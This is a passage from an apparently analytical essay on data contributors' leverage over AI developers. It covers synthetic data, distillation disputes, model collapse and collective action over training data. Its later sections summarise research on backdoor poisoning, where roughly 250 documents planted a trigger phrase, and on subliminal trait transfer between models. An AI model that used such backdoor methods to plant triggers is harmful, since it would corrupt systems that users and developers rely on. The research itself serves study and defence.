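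Another explanation needs no advance in synthetic data. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power took effect together. The timing fits this explanation, although gw does not claim to have proved it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) likewise sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, followed by rapid gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. He adds that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the test sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this pattern is an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

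Broader measures of ability did not show the same change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

Even if synthetic data did cause the fall, the result would mainly apply to programmers. Code is the easiest kind of text for a developer to generate and check, and better predictions of OpenAI's code are little evidence of whether a model can be trained without journalists' writing.

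Pretraining loss also does not capture one of the most important uses of synthetic data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic and pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage at which models practise on problems that a program can check. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports scores of 127 and 149 on a general index of ability and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Checkable problems could replace much human work in mathematics and programming without affecting the loss curve.

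Isolating the effect of synthetic data requires training the same large model with and without it, using equal computation. Kang and colleagues did this for models of up to 3 billion parameters, but no developer has published such a test for a leading commercial model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran the small-scale comparison of corpora from 2019 to 2025, but they did not examine whether synthetic data can enlarge a corpus without making the model worse. They have no particular reason to think it cannot, but they expect the main source of progress in pretraining to stall if the benefits of synthetic data prove limited. Developers would then have a strong reason to pay for human writing they do not yet have.

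## Training on another model's outputs

If a developer lacks some body of human writing but a rival has already trained a model on it, the developer can train on that model's answers and may not need to buy the writing or generate a substitute. Developers call this distillation. The model that learns is the student, and the model it imitates is the teacher.

### Learning from a teacher

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 to turn large models into smaller ones of similar ability, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Google still makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

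In soft distillation, the student model learns from the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 95% and Sydney at 4%, the student learns both the answer and the most likely wrong answer. In hard distillation, the student learns only from the text the teacher generates. A company that distils a rival's commercial model usually has to use hard distillation because the rival doesn't provide the full list of probabilities.

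In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Borkar, Chadha and colleagues measured what soft distillation adds to ordinary training. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages of 256 tokens each, then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages. One copy learned from the passages alone, and the other also learned to imitate the teacher's probabilities. On new text, the distilled copy closed 19% of the gap in perplexity (loss expressed on a different scale) between the ordinary copy and the teacher. In two other model families, distillation closed 78% of the gap, the figure Borkar and colleagues highlight.

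A student model usually needs far less data than its teacher did, because it is already pretrained and the teacher's answers focus on the abilities it lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three Chinese companies that obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, the total is about 16 billion tokens, or 0.16% of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

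### How exclusivity leaks away

Suppose an archive would raise the value of each of two developers' models from 40 to 100. With an equal split, its owner could charge each developer 30. But the owner licenses the archive to the first developer and refuses the second, which then trains on the first developer's model. If a share λ of the archive's value passes to the student, the most that the second developer would pay for the archive itself is

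price = ½ (1 − λ)(*V* − *b*)

where *V* is 100 and *b* is 40, as before.

| Share of the archive's value that passes (λ) | Second developer's outside option | What the owner can charge it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 30 |
| 50% | 70 | 15 |
| 80% | 88 | 6 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 |

At 80%, the second developer loses 12 instead of 60 if the owner refuses. The first developer will also pay less for exclusive rights, because a licence can no longer keep rivals from getting the archive's value.

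An owner who expects the leak can charge the first developer more. With an 80% leak, selling to the first developer reduces the owner's income from the second by 24, so the equal split gives a first price of 42 and a total of 48. That is still less than the 60 the owner would get without distillation. An author whose book the first developer took from a pirate library never gets to set that first price.

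Distillation also has costs, including access fees and the risk of a ban or a lawsuit. If these total 10, the second developer's outside option falls from 88 to 78, and the owner can charge it 11 instead of 6. The owner therefore gains when the first developer makes its model harder to distil, and could ask for the licence to require this. Vincent and colleagues likewise urge people who produce information to license it in ways that stop AI companies from training on it through "backdoor access".

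### Skills, facts and exact text

How much passes from one model to another depends on what the contributor supplied. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separated skills from facts in four small models. Each "fact" was a random table that turned two digits into a third, so a model could not work out an entry it had never learned. The skill was combining results from several tables in a branching order, after the student model had practised only simple chains.

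Student models whose teacher had the skill solved 79.1% of problems with branching patterns that neither model had been trained on, compared with 0.7% when the teacher lacked it. When the teacher had instead learned five extra tables, its students answered only 13.1% of single questions about them and 0.5% of problems in which every step needed one. Results on real questions were similar, with distillation raising competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but not improving recall of recent facts.

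These figures probably understate how easily facts leak to a rival. Tang and Yang's students wrote their own answers, and training reduced a measure of how far their probabilities were from the teacher's:

reverse KL = Σ p(student) × log [ p(student) / p(teacher) ]

The sum runs over every possible next token and weights each one by the student's probability, so a correct answer to which the student gives a very low probability has little effect. Forward KL swaps the two models and weights by the teacher's probability. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer a 99% chance, the student gives it 0.1%, and both divide the rest in the same proportions. Forward KL then pushes up the student's score for the right answer about 86 times as strongly as reverse KL does. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, much more factual knowledge passed to the student. A company that buys a teacher's written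 answers can train on them, which has the same aim as forward KL.

The company still gets only what its prompts elicit. A teacher model trained on a local newspaper's archive will not produce details of a 1987 planning dispute unless a prompt brings it up, and the campaigns Anthropic detected concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. The results also depend on when distillation happens. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that moderate distillation during pretraining tended to improve both recall and reasoning, whereas distilling into a model that had already learned a great deal favoured reasoning over recall.

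A student model trained on long worked solutions may not need the facts in them to be correct. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) attributes much of the benefit to general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, which a student can learn from solutions that contain errors. Students can also learn bad habits. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), students picked up a teacher's overconfidence without the knowledge to justify it, and gave fluent but false answers.

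Exact text passes least from teacher to student. Borkar and colleagues gave each model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not. The student reproduced only 18 of these, even though it had also trained on them. Hard distillation passed on 2.7 times as many, which would still be about 2.5% of the 1,955.

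Leakage therefore most harms people who supply methods, such as programmers who write worked solutions or professionals who demonstrate a task. Owners of rare facts keep more of their bargaining power, because a rival would have to extract those facts one question at a time. Little of a novel's wording is likely to pass to a rival's model, but that protects the novelist's income only if developers are paying for the wording.

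### The disputes of 2025 and 2026

The best-known accusations concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Just Security reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. After DeepSeek launched its R1 model, David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

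OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations in February 2026. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, attributed more than 13 million exchanges with the model to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

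The American companies based their complaints partly on their terms of service. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* quotes an OpenAI memo in which the company accepts that distillation has legitimate uses but forbids customers to use its outputs to create "imitation frontier AI models". Breaking such terms is a breach of contract, and Toner adds that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as improperly acquiring trade secrets. But a contract binds only its parties, so OpenAI's terms give a newspaper no claim against a company that distils the newspaper's articles out of an OpenAI model.

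American companies distil one another's models too. Semafor reports that Elon Musk admitted in court during his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent.

The dispute between governments grew after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and called distillation widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). Within days, Beijing accused American firms of training on the outputs of Chinese models (AFP, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

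In September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies' claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason for Chinese progress, and that it can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. Settling this disagreement would require comparing the same model trained with and without the distilled data, not just counting accounts and exchanges. None of the accusers has published such a comparison. Without one, nobody outside these companies can reliably estimate λ for a commercial model.

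So far the US government has mostly issued warnings. By mid-October it had not put any developer on its export blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proposal in Congress. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China recommended penalizing "illicit extraction". It also found that American firms were helping supply the data that trains Chinese models, so some contributors or intermediaries evidently have a second buyer.

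Courts have not settled whether distilling a rival's language model is unlawful. In October, a US appeals court ruled against a defunct startup that had used content from Westlaw, a legal database, but said it was not deciding a generative AI case. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the ruling's reasoning in AI cases almost immediately.

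### The charge of inconsistency

The companies that object to distillation face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for training on their work without permission. According to TechRound, Musk mocked Anthropic's complaint by pointing to its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of "a clear double standard", as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Vincent and colleagues treat the companies' and creators' complaints as one economic problem, because a model's outputs, like an author's work, are cheap to copy.

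Anthropic replies that distillation is generally legitimate, but objects that these companies used fraudulent accounts and evaded its regional restrictions. It also argues that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to help make biological weapons.

This position can be legally consistent, since a developer can believe both that copyright law allows training on lawfully obtained books and that customers must keep to their contracts. The complaint about fraudulent access distinguishes a distiller from a crawler that reads open web pages, but not from a developer that downloads books from a pirate library. The safety argument also rests on a real difference, because copying a novel does not spread instructions for making weapons.

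But Anthropic also complains that rivals can acquire its capabilities at "a fraction of the cost" of developing them. Authors can make the same complaint about a model that learned from their books and now competes with them. On this point, the developers are asking for protection from a loss they have asked authors to accept.

Developers are also better able than authors to protect themselves. An author cannot tell who is copying a published book, whereas Anthropic can look for suspicious patterns across thousands of accounts and close the accounts involved. According to Zhou, Anthropic introduced a feature in October that stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

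### Whether influence survives the copying

A contributor might still affect how a second developer's model behaves, even if that developer pays them nothing. A student model can easily pick up traits that appear in its teacher model's answers, such as a cautious tone or a preference for one style of code. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026 that traits can also pass through data unrelated to them, an effect known as subliminal learning.

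*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers or games of chess. They removed any answers that referred to owls and trained a student model on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction. For comparison, they trained a second student on answers from a teacher without the instruction. If the first student favours owls more than the second, the preference must have passed through the numbers or chess moves.

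*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, and a student that imitates the teacher's outputs learns a shift in a similar direction. This works mainly when both start from the same model, presumably because the direction then has the same meaning in each. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect does not appear when the starting models differ, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects.

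Hidden traits are therefore more likely to spread among one developer's models than from Claude to a Chinese rival. When they do spread, they may be hard to remove. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering data by its meaning may not control what a student model picks up from its teacher.

None of this shows that an ordinary contributor's influence passes from teacher to student. The researchers gave the teacher its trait directly, through instructions or extra training, and did not trace it to particular authors in a huge corpus. The two people who wrote about a small town's history would probably have little effect on a student, because it would learn their account only if somebody asked the teacher about the town. People whose judgements shaped how the teacher answers in general have a better chance of influencing the student, because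 their effect shows in almost every output.

A company that copies a model can also change what it copies. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, the people who helped make Claude's answers frank would have contributed to a model that avoids discussing them.

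## Whether models still need fresh human data: the model collapse findings

Distillation and synthetic data both let a developer train a model on another model's output. If developers could repeat this indefinitely without loss, they would need no more human writing, and self-sufficiency, the fourth premise of the erosion claim, would hold. The main evidence against it is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers train successive models on model output. Model collapse does not prove, however, that AI companies will always need people or that people will always have bargaining power.

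### How variety disappears

Suppose the true data follows a bell curve with a variance (the average squared distance from the centre) of 1. A developer draws 100 samples and fits a bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the centre and variance that make those samples most probable. The developer then discards the samples, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating this.

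The fitted centre is the average of the samples, so it lies a little closer to them than the true centre does. Measured from there, the samples look less spread out than the curve they came from, by a factor of 99/100 on average. The next round starts from the narrower curve, so after *t* rounds the expected variance is

0.99^*t*

or about 37% of the original after 100 rounds. In a typical run only about 13% is left, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull up the average. The centre also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Larger samples slow the process greatly. With 10,000 samples per round, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still 99% of the original.

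A larger corpus does not protect rare facts in the same way. Suppose a corpus mentions a fact once, and a model generates a new corpus of the same size in which every fact is as likely to appear as before. There is a 37% chance that the new corpus won't mention the fact, in which case later models cannot learn it. After five rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 73%, compared with 4% for a fact that started with ten mentions. These figures are the same whether the corpus has a million tokens or ten trillion.

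### The first experiments on language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made model collapse famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare events, from late collapse, when its output barely resembles the original data. Small samples are the main cause, but errors also arise when a model cannot represent the true pattern exactly or when training does not find the best fit. The researchers proved that the variance in the bell-curve example shrinks to zero even if the developer corrects the estimate for its 1% bias.

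Their language experiment fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small pretrained model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after each 64-token passage, and these continuations became the training data for the next model. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement when the researchers kept none of the original text. When they mixed in a random 10% of it at every generation, performance fell only slightly.

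Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

The experiment probably exaggerates how fast variety disappears in practice. Its models generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and so avoids unusual ones from the start. Developers also have no reason to discard nearly all their original data.

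### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the original data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories. Each model generated a new set of stories of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch, either on that set alone or on that set plus all the earlier data. Loss rose over the generations when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they kept everything. The larger amount of text did not by itself explain the difference, because models trained on equally large but wholly synthetic sets still got worse, though more slowly.

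The researchers also derived the result for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If E₁ is the first model's error, the error after *n* rounds is

replacing: E₁ × *n*

keeping: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while keeping it multiplies the error by 1.63. The data added in round 10 makes up only a tenth of the corpus at that point, so its random errors have much less effect than if it had replaced the earlier data. In the bell-curve example, a developer that keeps all its samples still has about 98% of the original variance after 100 rounds, although only 1% of the samples are original.

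GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the "original" children's stories in the language experiment, so it shows the value of keeping the starting data even when that data is synthetic. In a test on photographs of faces, error still rose slowly when the original data was kept, and the generated faces seemed to lose details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

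### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about mixtures of real and synthetic data. For a large training set, their regression model has an error of about

σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of quantities to estimate, and σ² is the noise in the data. The synthetic share of the data is p, and c² measures how far the synthetic data is from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

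Suppose d is 100, n is a million, and σ² and c² are both 1. With only real data, the error is 0.0001. If 1% of the data is synthetic, the error doubles to 0.0002, and adding more data in the same proportions can't bring it below 0.0001. If 10% is synthetic, the error is about 0.01, a hundred times the error with only real data. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because the best weight approaches zero as the data grows.

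The researchers also trained small GPT-2-style models on mixtures of stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from extra data. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, as the theory predicts.

| | Replacing data | Keeping all data | Strong model collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Only the latest model's output | Original data and every model's output | Real and synthetic data in fixed proportions |
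| What grows | Number of rounds | Number of rounds and the corpus | The corpus |
| Errors in synthetic data | Random, and they add up | Random, but each round's count for less | A fixed gap from the real data |
| Resulting error | Grows without limit | Stays below 1.65 times the first model's | Stops falling |

Gerstgrasser's and Dohmatob's results are compatible because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided collapse if its error is bounded, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed if extra data doesn't help. When a developer keeps all its data for 100 rounds, its corpus becomes 100 times as large, yet the model's error is 1.63 times what it was at the start. With 100 times as much real data, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its starting value.

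Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because developers keep real data and improve their filters, but they expect models to lose some rare material. In the simplest mathematical account, where each model trains only on its predecessor's output, developers using a corpus as large as the public web could train trillions of models before total collapse. Visible damage can come much sooner, however. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, found that image models trained this way could only copy their training images after several rounds. Starting with more real images delayed this.

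The most important assumption in strong model collapse, in practice, is that the gap, c², is fixed, but developers can narrow it with better generators. Raw web pages also differ from the text a developer wants a model to write, so good synthetic text may have a smaller gap than the pages it replaces. This may be one reason mixtures of web pages and rephrased text have done better than web pages alone.

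### Checking the output

In the experiments described so far, each model trained on the unfiltered output of the previous one. Developers usually have a person, a program or a better model reject bad synthetic examples before training. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed repeated rounds of generating data, checking it and retraining. In their regression model, the checker accepts examples that are close enough to its own estimate of the truth. This filtering removes random errors but introduces the checker's bias, so it helps only when that bias is small enough.

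In the long run, the model converges to the checker's estimate. Suppose the true value is 100, the first model's estimate is 110 and the checker's is 98. If each round halves the model's distance from the checker, its next estimates are 104, 101, 99.5 and 98.75, approaching 98. The error falls from 10 to 0.5 in three rounds, then rises towards 2. A stricter checker gets the model to 98 faster, but the model converges to the true value only if the checker is unbiased.

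Yi and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and, in each round, kept the best 10% of its output as judged by a checker trained on 60,000 real images. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. A generator trained on all 60,000 images scored 17.56. Without a checker, quality fell severely, and weak checkers produced smaller gains or a decline. The improvement therefore depended on human data that reached the generator through the checker.

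The same was true of a small language model trained to summarise news. A checker compared each synthetic summary with a human-written one and kept the best eighth. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while a model trained on unfiltered summaries stayed near its starting score.

Stricter checking is not always better. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a checker that knows the true answers and accepts any response within a set margin. When that margin is already small relative to the random variation in the responses, halving it can cut the error inherited from the first model to about one-sixteenth, but it also halves the number of accepted examples. If the developer updates only some of the model's parameters, the loss of examples can outweigh the gain. Some randomness in the responses helps because it gives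 the checker better answers to choose from.

Sheen and Zhou cite experiments in which checked synthetic data worked better than a full human-written dataset. When a program can check the data, developers may be able to continue for many rounds with little new human work. When it can't, the checker still relies on people's judgements. Selecting text by preference can also reduce variety, since each new model learns to write more of what the judges like best. Verification therefore reduces the need for people who write examples, but gives more influence to the people whose standards the checker applies.

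### What an archive can and cannot replace

Those who argue that models will always need people conflate the need for some human data, the need for new human data, and the need for a particular group's data.

The evidence that developers need some human data is fairly strong, at least where no program can check the output. But archived human data can meet this need, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that leading developers collected their archives while human writing still dominated the web. Those archives are already part of the developers' outside option. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes collapse as generally irreversible, but a developer that kept its archive can still train a new model.

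Even research that calls for a continuing supply of human data does not necessarily call for new writing. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) defines human data as anything drawn from a fixed outside distribution, and repeated samples from a large archive come close to that. The paper calculates a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, which rises steeply as the rarest outcome gets rarer. If that outcome has a probability of 1% and the model samples at its natural probabilities, the formula gives about 20,000 human examples for every synthetic one. Much less is needed in the simplest case, where training is perfect and any steady supply of human data would keep the model stable.

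Models need new human data because the world changes, which is a separate problem from collapse. The main studies of collapse assume that the truth stays the same while models drift away from it. Suppose the true data follow a bell curve whose centre moves in one direction by a tenth of a standard deviation each year. After ten years, a model trained on the original data will be off by one standard deviation, however much of that data it has and however carefully it is trained.

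An archive that ends in 2026 contains no reports of a 2027 election and no examples of slang coined later. A model can guess at these, but somebody has to observe what happened. These observers can withhold something that developers do not already have. Their power is limited if others record the same events or if developers can get the information from their own users. For example, people who ask a chatbot about last night's storm tell the developer about the storm and supply a sample of current language.

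Archives also contain little about rare groups and languages, and repeated training on model output is most likely to lose that material. Shumailov and colleagues warn that low-probability events often concern marginalised groups. If a language has only a few thousand pages online, a model cannot generate the vocabulary and idioms missing from those pages, so synthetic data cannot replace new writing by its speakers. But speakers can charge for that writing only if a developer wants to serve them. A developer that expects few customers may choose to do without it, even if its model then handles the language poorly.

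Even a permanent need for new writing would not give every group of writers bargaining power. Suppose a developer needs 1 trillion tokens of new human text a year and people produce 5 trillion that would do equally well. A group could create a shortage by withholding its text only if it controlled more than 4 trillion of those tokens, or 80% of the supply, because otherwise the developer could buy enough from others.

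### The price of text known to be human

As model output fills more of the web, developers might pay extra for text they know people wrote. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026) models such a market. It assumes that human data contributes more to quality as the synthetic share of the market rises, so it doesn't show whether the price of human text has risen.

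The paper also reports an experiment that repeatedly retrained models on a web corpus with different shares of synthetic text. According to the fitted curve, perplexity rises by about 2% after ten generations if 10% of the text is synthetic, but more than quadruples if 90% is. A developer whose filters keep the synthetic share low would therefore have little reason to pay much extra for text guaranteed to be human-written.

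Buyers must also be able to tell human text from synthetic text. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for judging an unlabelled corpus. Economists call this a lemons problem, after used cars whose faults only the seller knows. Suppose an article is worth $10 to a developer if a person wrote it and $2 if a model did, and half the articles for sale are human-written. A developer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $6. If an article costs a person $8 to write, human writers leave the market, and the developer then pays only $2. In this case, synthetic text has lowered the price of human text even though the developer values human text as much as before.

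Sellers who can prove where their text came from avoid this problem. A newspaper can show reporters' notes and editing histories, and a broadcaster has recordings. A blogger may have no proof that a developer would accept, or an audit may cost more than the blog is worth. Any premium is therefore likely to go to aggregators and organisations with good records.

Old text needs less proof that people wrote it, because nearly everything on the web before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was written without a modern language model. Common Crawl offers dated copies of web pages for free, so owners of old material can charge for it only if developers do not already have it, as with private archives and undigitised books.

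Shumailov and colleagues predicted that data about genuine human interactions with AI systems would become more valuable. Developers of popular chatbots already collect that data from their users, so they may gain more from its rising value than the people who supply it.

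## When a small number of documents changes a model

The fifth premise of the erosion claim is that contributors who cannot affect a model's general performance cannot affect its behaviour either. Researchers can test this by adding the same few documents to training corpora of different sizes and checking whether their effect on the model's behaviour fades as the corpus grows.

### A fixed number of documents

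Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest test of this kind on pretraining. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 altered documents into each model's training text. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in a prompt. A hundred documents did not have this effect. But 250 did at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

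The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of four books. They made up 0.0035% of the text used to train a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the text used to train the largest model. Scale reduces a text's contribution to overall performance far more than it reduced the effect of these documents. Under the 2022 scaling law, removing 420,000 ordinary tokens from a 10-trillion-token corpus would raise loss by about a billionth.

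Souly and colleagues got a similar result when they trained an existing model to switch from English to German on cue. They got it again in fine-tuning, where they increased the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Each time, success depended mainly on the number of altered examples and hardly on their share. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra ordinary text.

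The fifth premise is therefore false as stated, but the effect was very narrow. The models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared, and making a model produce gibberish in response to a phrase does not help people who want it to describe their town or profession fairly. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the switch to German, and the researchers did not test whether any of the pretraining effects would survive realistic post-training. The fixed count may also not hold for more complex behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a case in which 2,500 and even 50,000 documents had almost no effect in a 100-billion-token corpus, while 0.1% of the corpus had a clear effect. However, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding ordinary data during fine-tuning can sometimes strengthen a rare pattern if there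 are enough examples of it.

Damage to a model's general quality does depend on share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with and without corrupted text and found that

relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × p^a

where p is the corrupted share of the corpus. Both C and a were higher in larger models, so a larger model suffers more from a heavily corrupted corpus, but the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. In most simple theories of learning, a is 2, and a tenfold smaller share does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues' theory allows other values, because it assumes that rare examples carry much of the information. With one typical setting, a is about 0.67 if the data and the number of things to learn from it grow together, and 1.5 if data is plentiful. A tenfold smaller share then does about a fifth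 or a thirtieth of the damage. A group trying to make a whole model worse would therefore find its documents diluted as the corpus grew.

### Algorithmic collective action

Contributors can also coordinate to change how a model treats them. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues set out the theory in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). A collective makes up a share α of the people whose data trains a classifier, and its members edit their data in an agreed way. In the main example, freelancers add the same mark to their résumés and list the same skill, so that the classifier learns to connect the two. The collective's success, S, is the probability that the classifier assigns that skill to a new résumé with the mark.

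If the classifier fits its training data as well as possible, then

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ × Δ

where ξ is the share of other people's résumés that already contain the mark. Δ measures how strongly those résumés point to a different skill, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). In words, a collective does well if it is large compared with the number of outsiders who happen to use its mark, or if those outsiders mostly have the right skill anyway.

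Suppose 0.1% of other résumés contain the mark and all of them point to another skill. A collective with 1% of the résumés is then guaranteed a success rate of at least 90%. The guarantee falls to 50% for a collective with 0.2% and almost disappears at 0.1%, though actual success may be higher. If the mark were ten times rarer among other résumés, the collective with 0.1% would also have the 90% guarantee.

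*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the bound for a classifier that fits the data less well. It replaces Δ with ((1 − ε)Δ + ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε measures the misfit. With an ε of 0.1, the 1% collective's guarantee falls only from 90% to 88%.

Mistakes by members are a bigger problem. Karan and colleagues trained a small language model to classify 20,000 résumés. A collective with 100 of the résumés (0.5%) succeeded nearly every time when everyone followed the plan, but less than 60% of the time when many members used the wrong mark and listed the wrong skill. A collective half that size with a 10% error rate did better than the larger one with a 40% error rate. The smaller collective had only about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60, so the incorrect résumés must have lowered the success rate themselves. An organiser with 50 members may therefore gain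 more from instructing them carefully than from recruiting 50 more.

Rival collectives can interfere with each other. If two groups of equal size use the same mark for different skills, the guarantee for each falls to zero. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, show that the penalty depends on how often others use a group's mark and how many of them want a different result. Groups with the same goal don't add to each other's penalty. A group rarely knows what others are planning, so *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives guarantees that each group can calculate from its own data and rough information about the other groups.

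A collective's absolute size matters too. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out that members have to estimate which edits will work and can pool their data to do so. One per cent of users is 100 people on a platform with 10,000 users and 10,000 people on a platform with a million. The larger group's estimates would have about a tenth of the random error. Larger platforms may therefore be more vulnerable to a collective with the same share of users.

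A company can make all this harder by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model by capping each example's influence and adding random noise. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, tested it on résumés, two sets of images and bank marketing records. Stronger privacy consistently raised the share a collective needed, but it made the company's model less accurate. They conclude that a company could not block a sizeable collective this way without making its model uncompetitive. They looked for cases of companies using privacy as a pretext for resisting collective action and found none.

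### Count and share

One result seems to make the number of documents decisive and the other the share. The collective's bound can be rearranged to show how they fit together. To guarantee success S, a collective needs at least

n = M × Δ / (1 − S)

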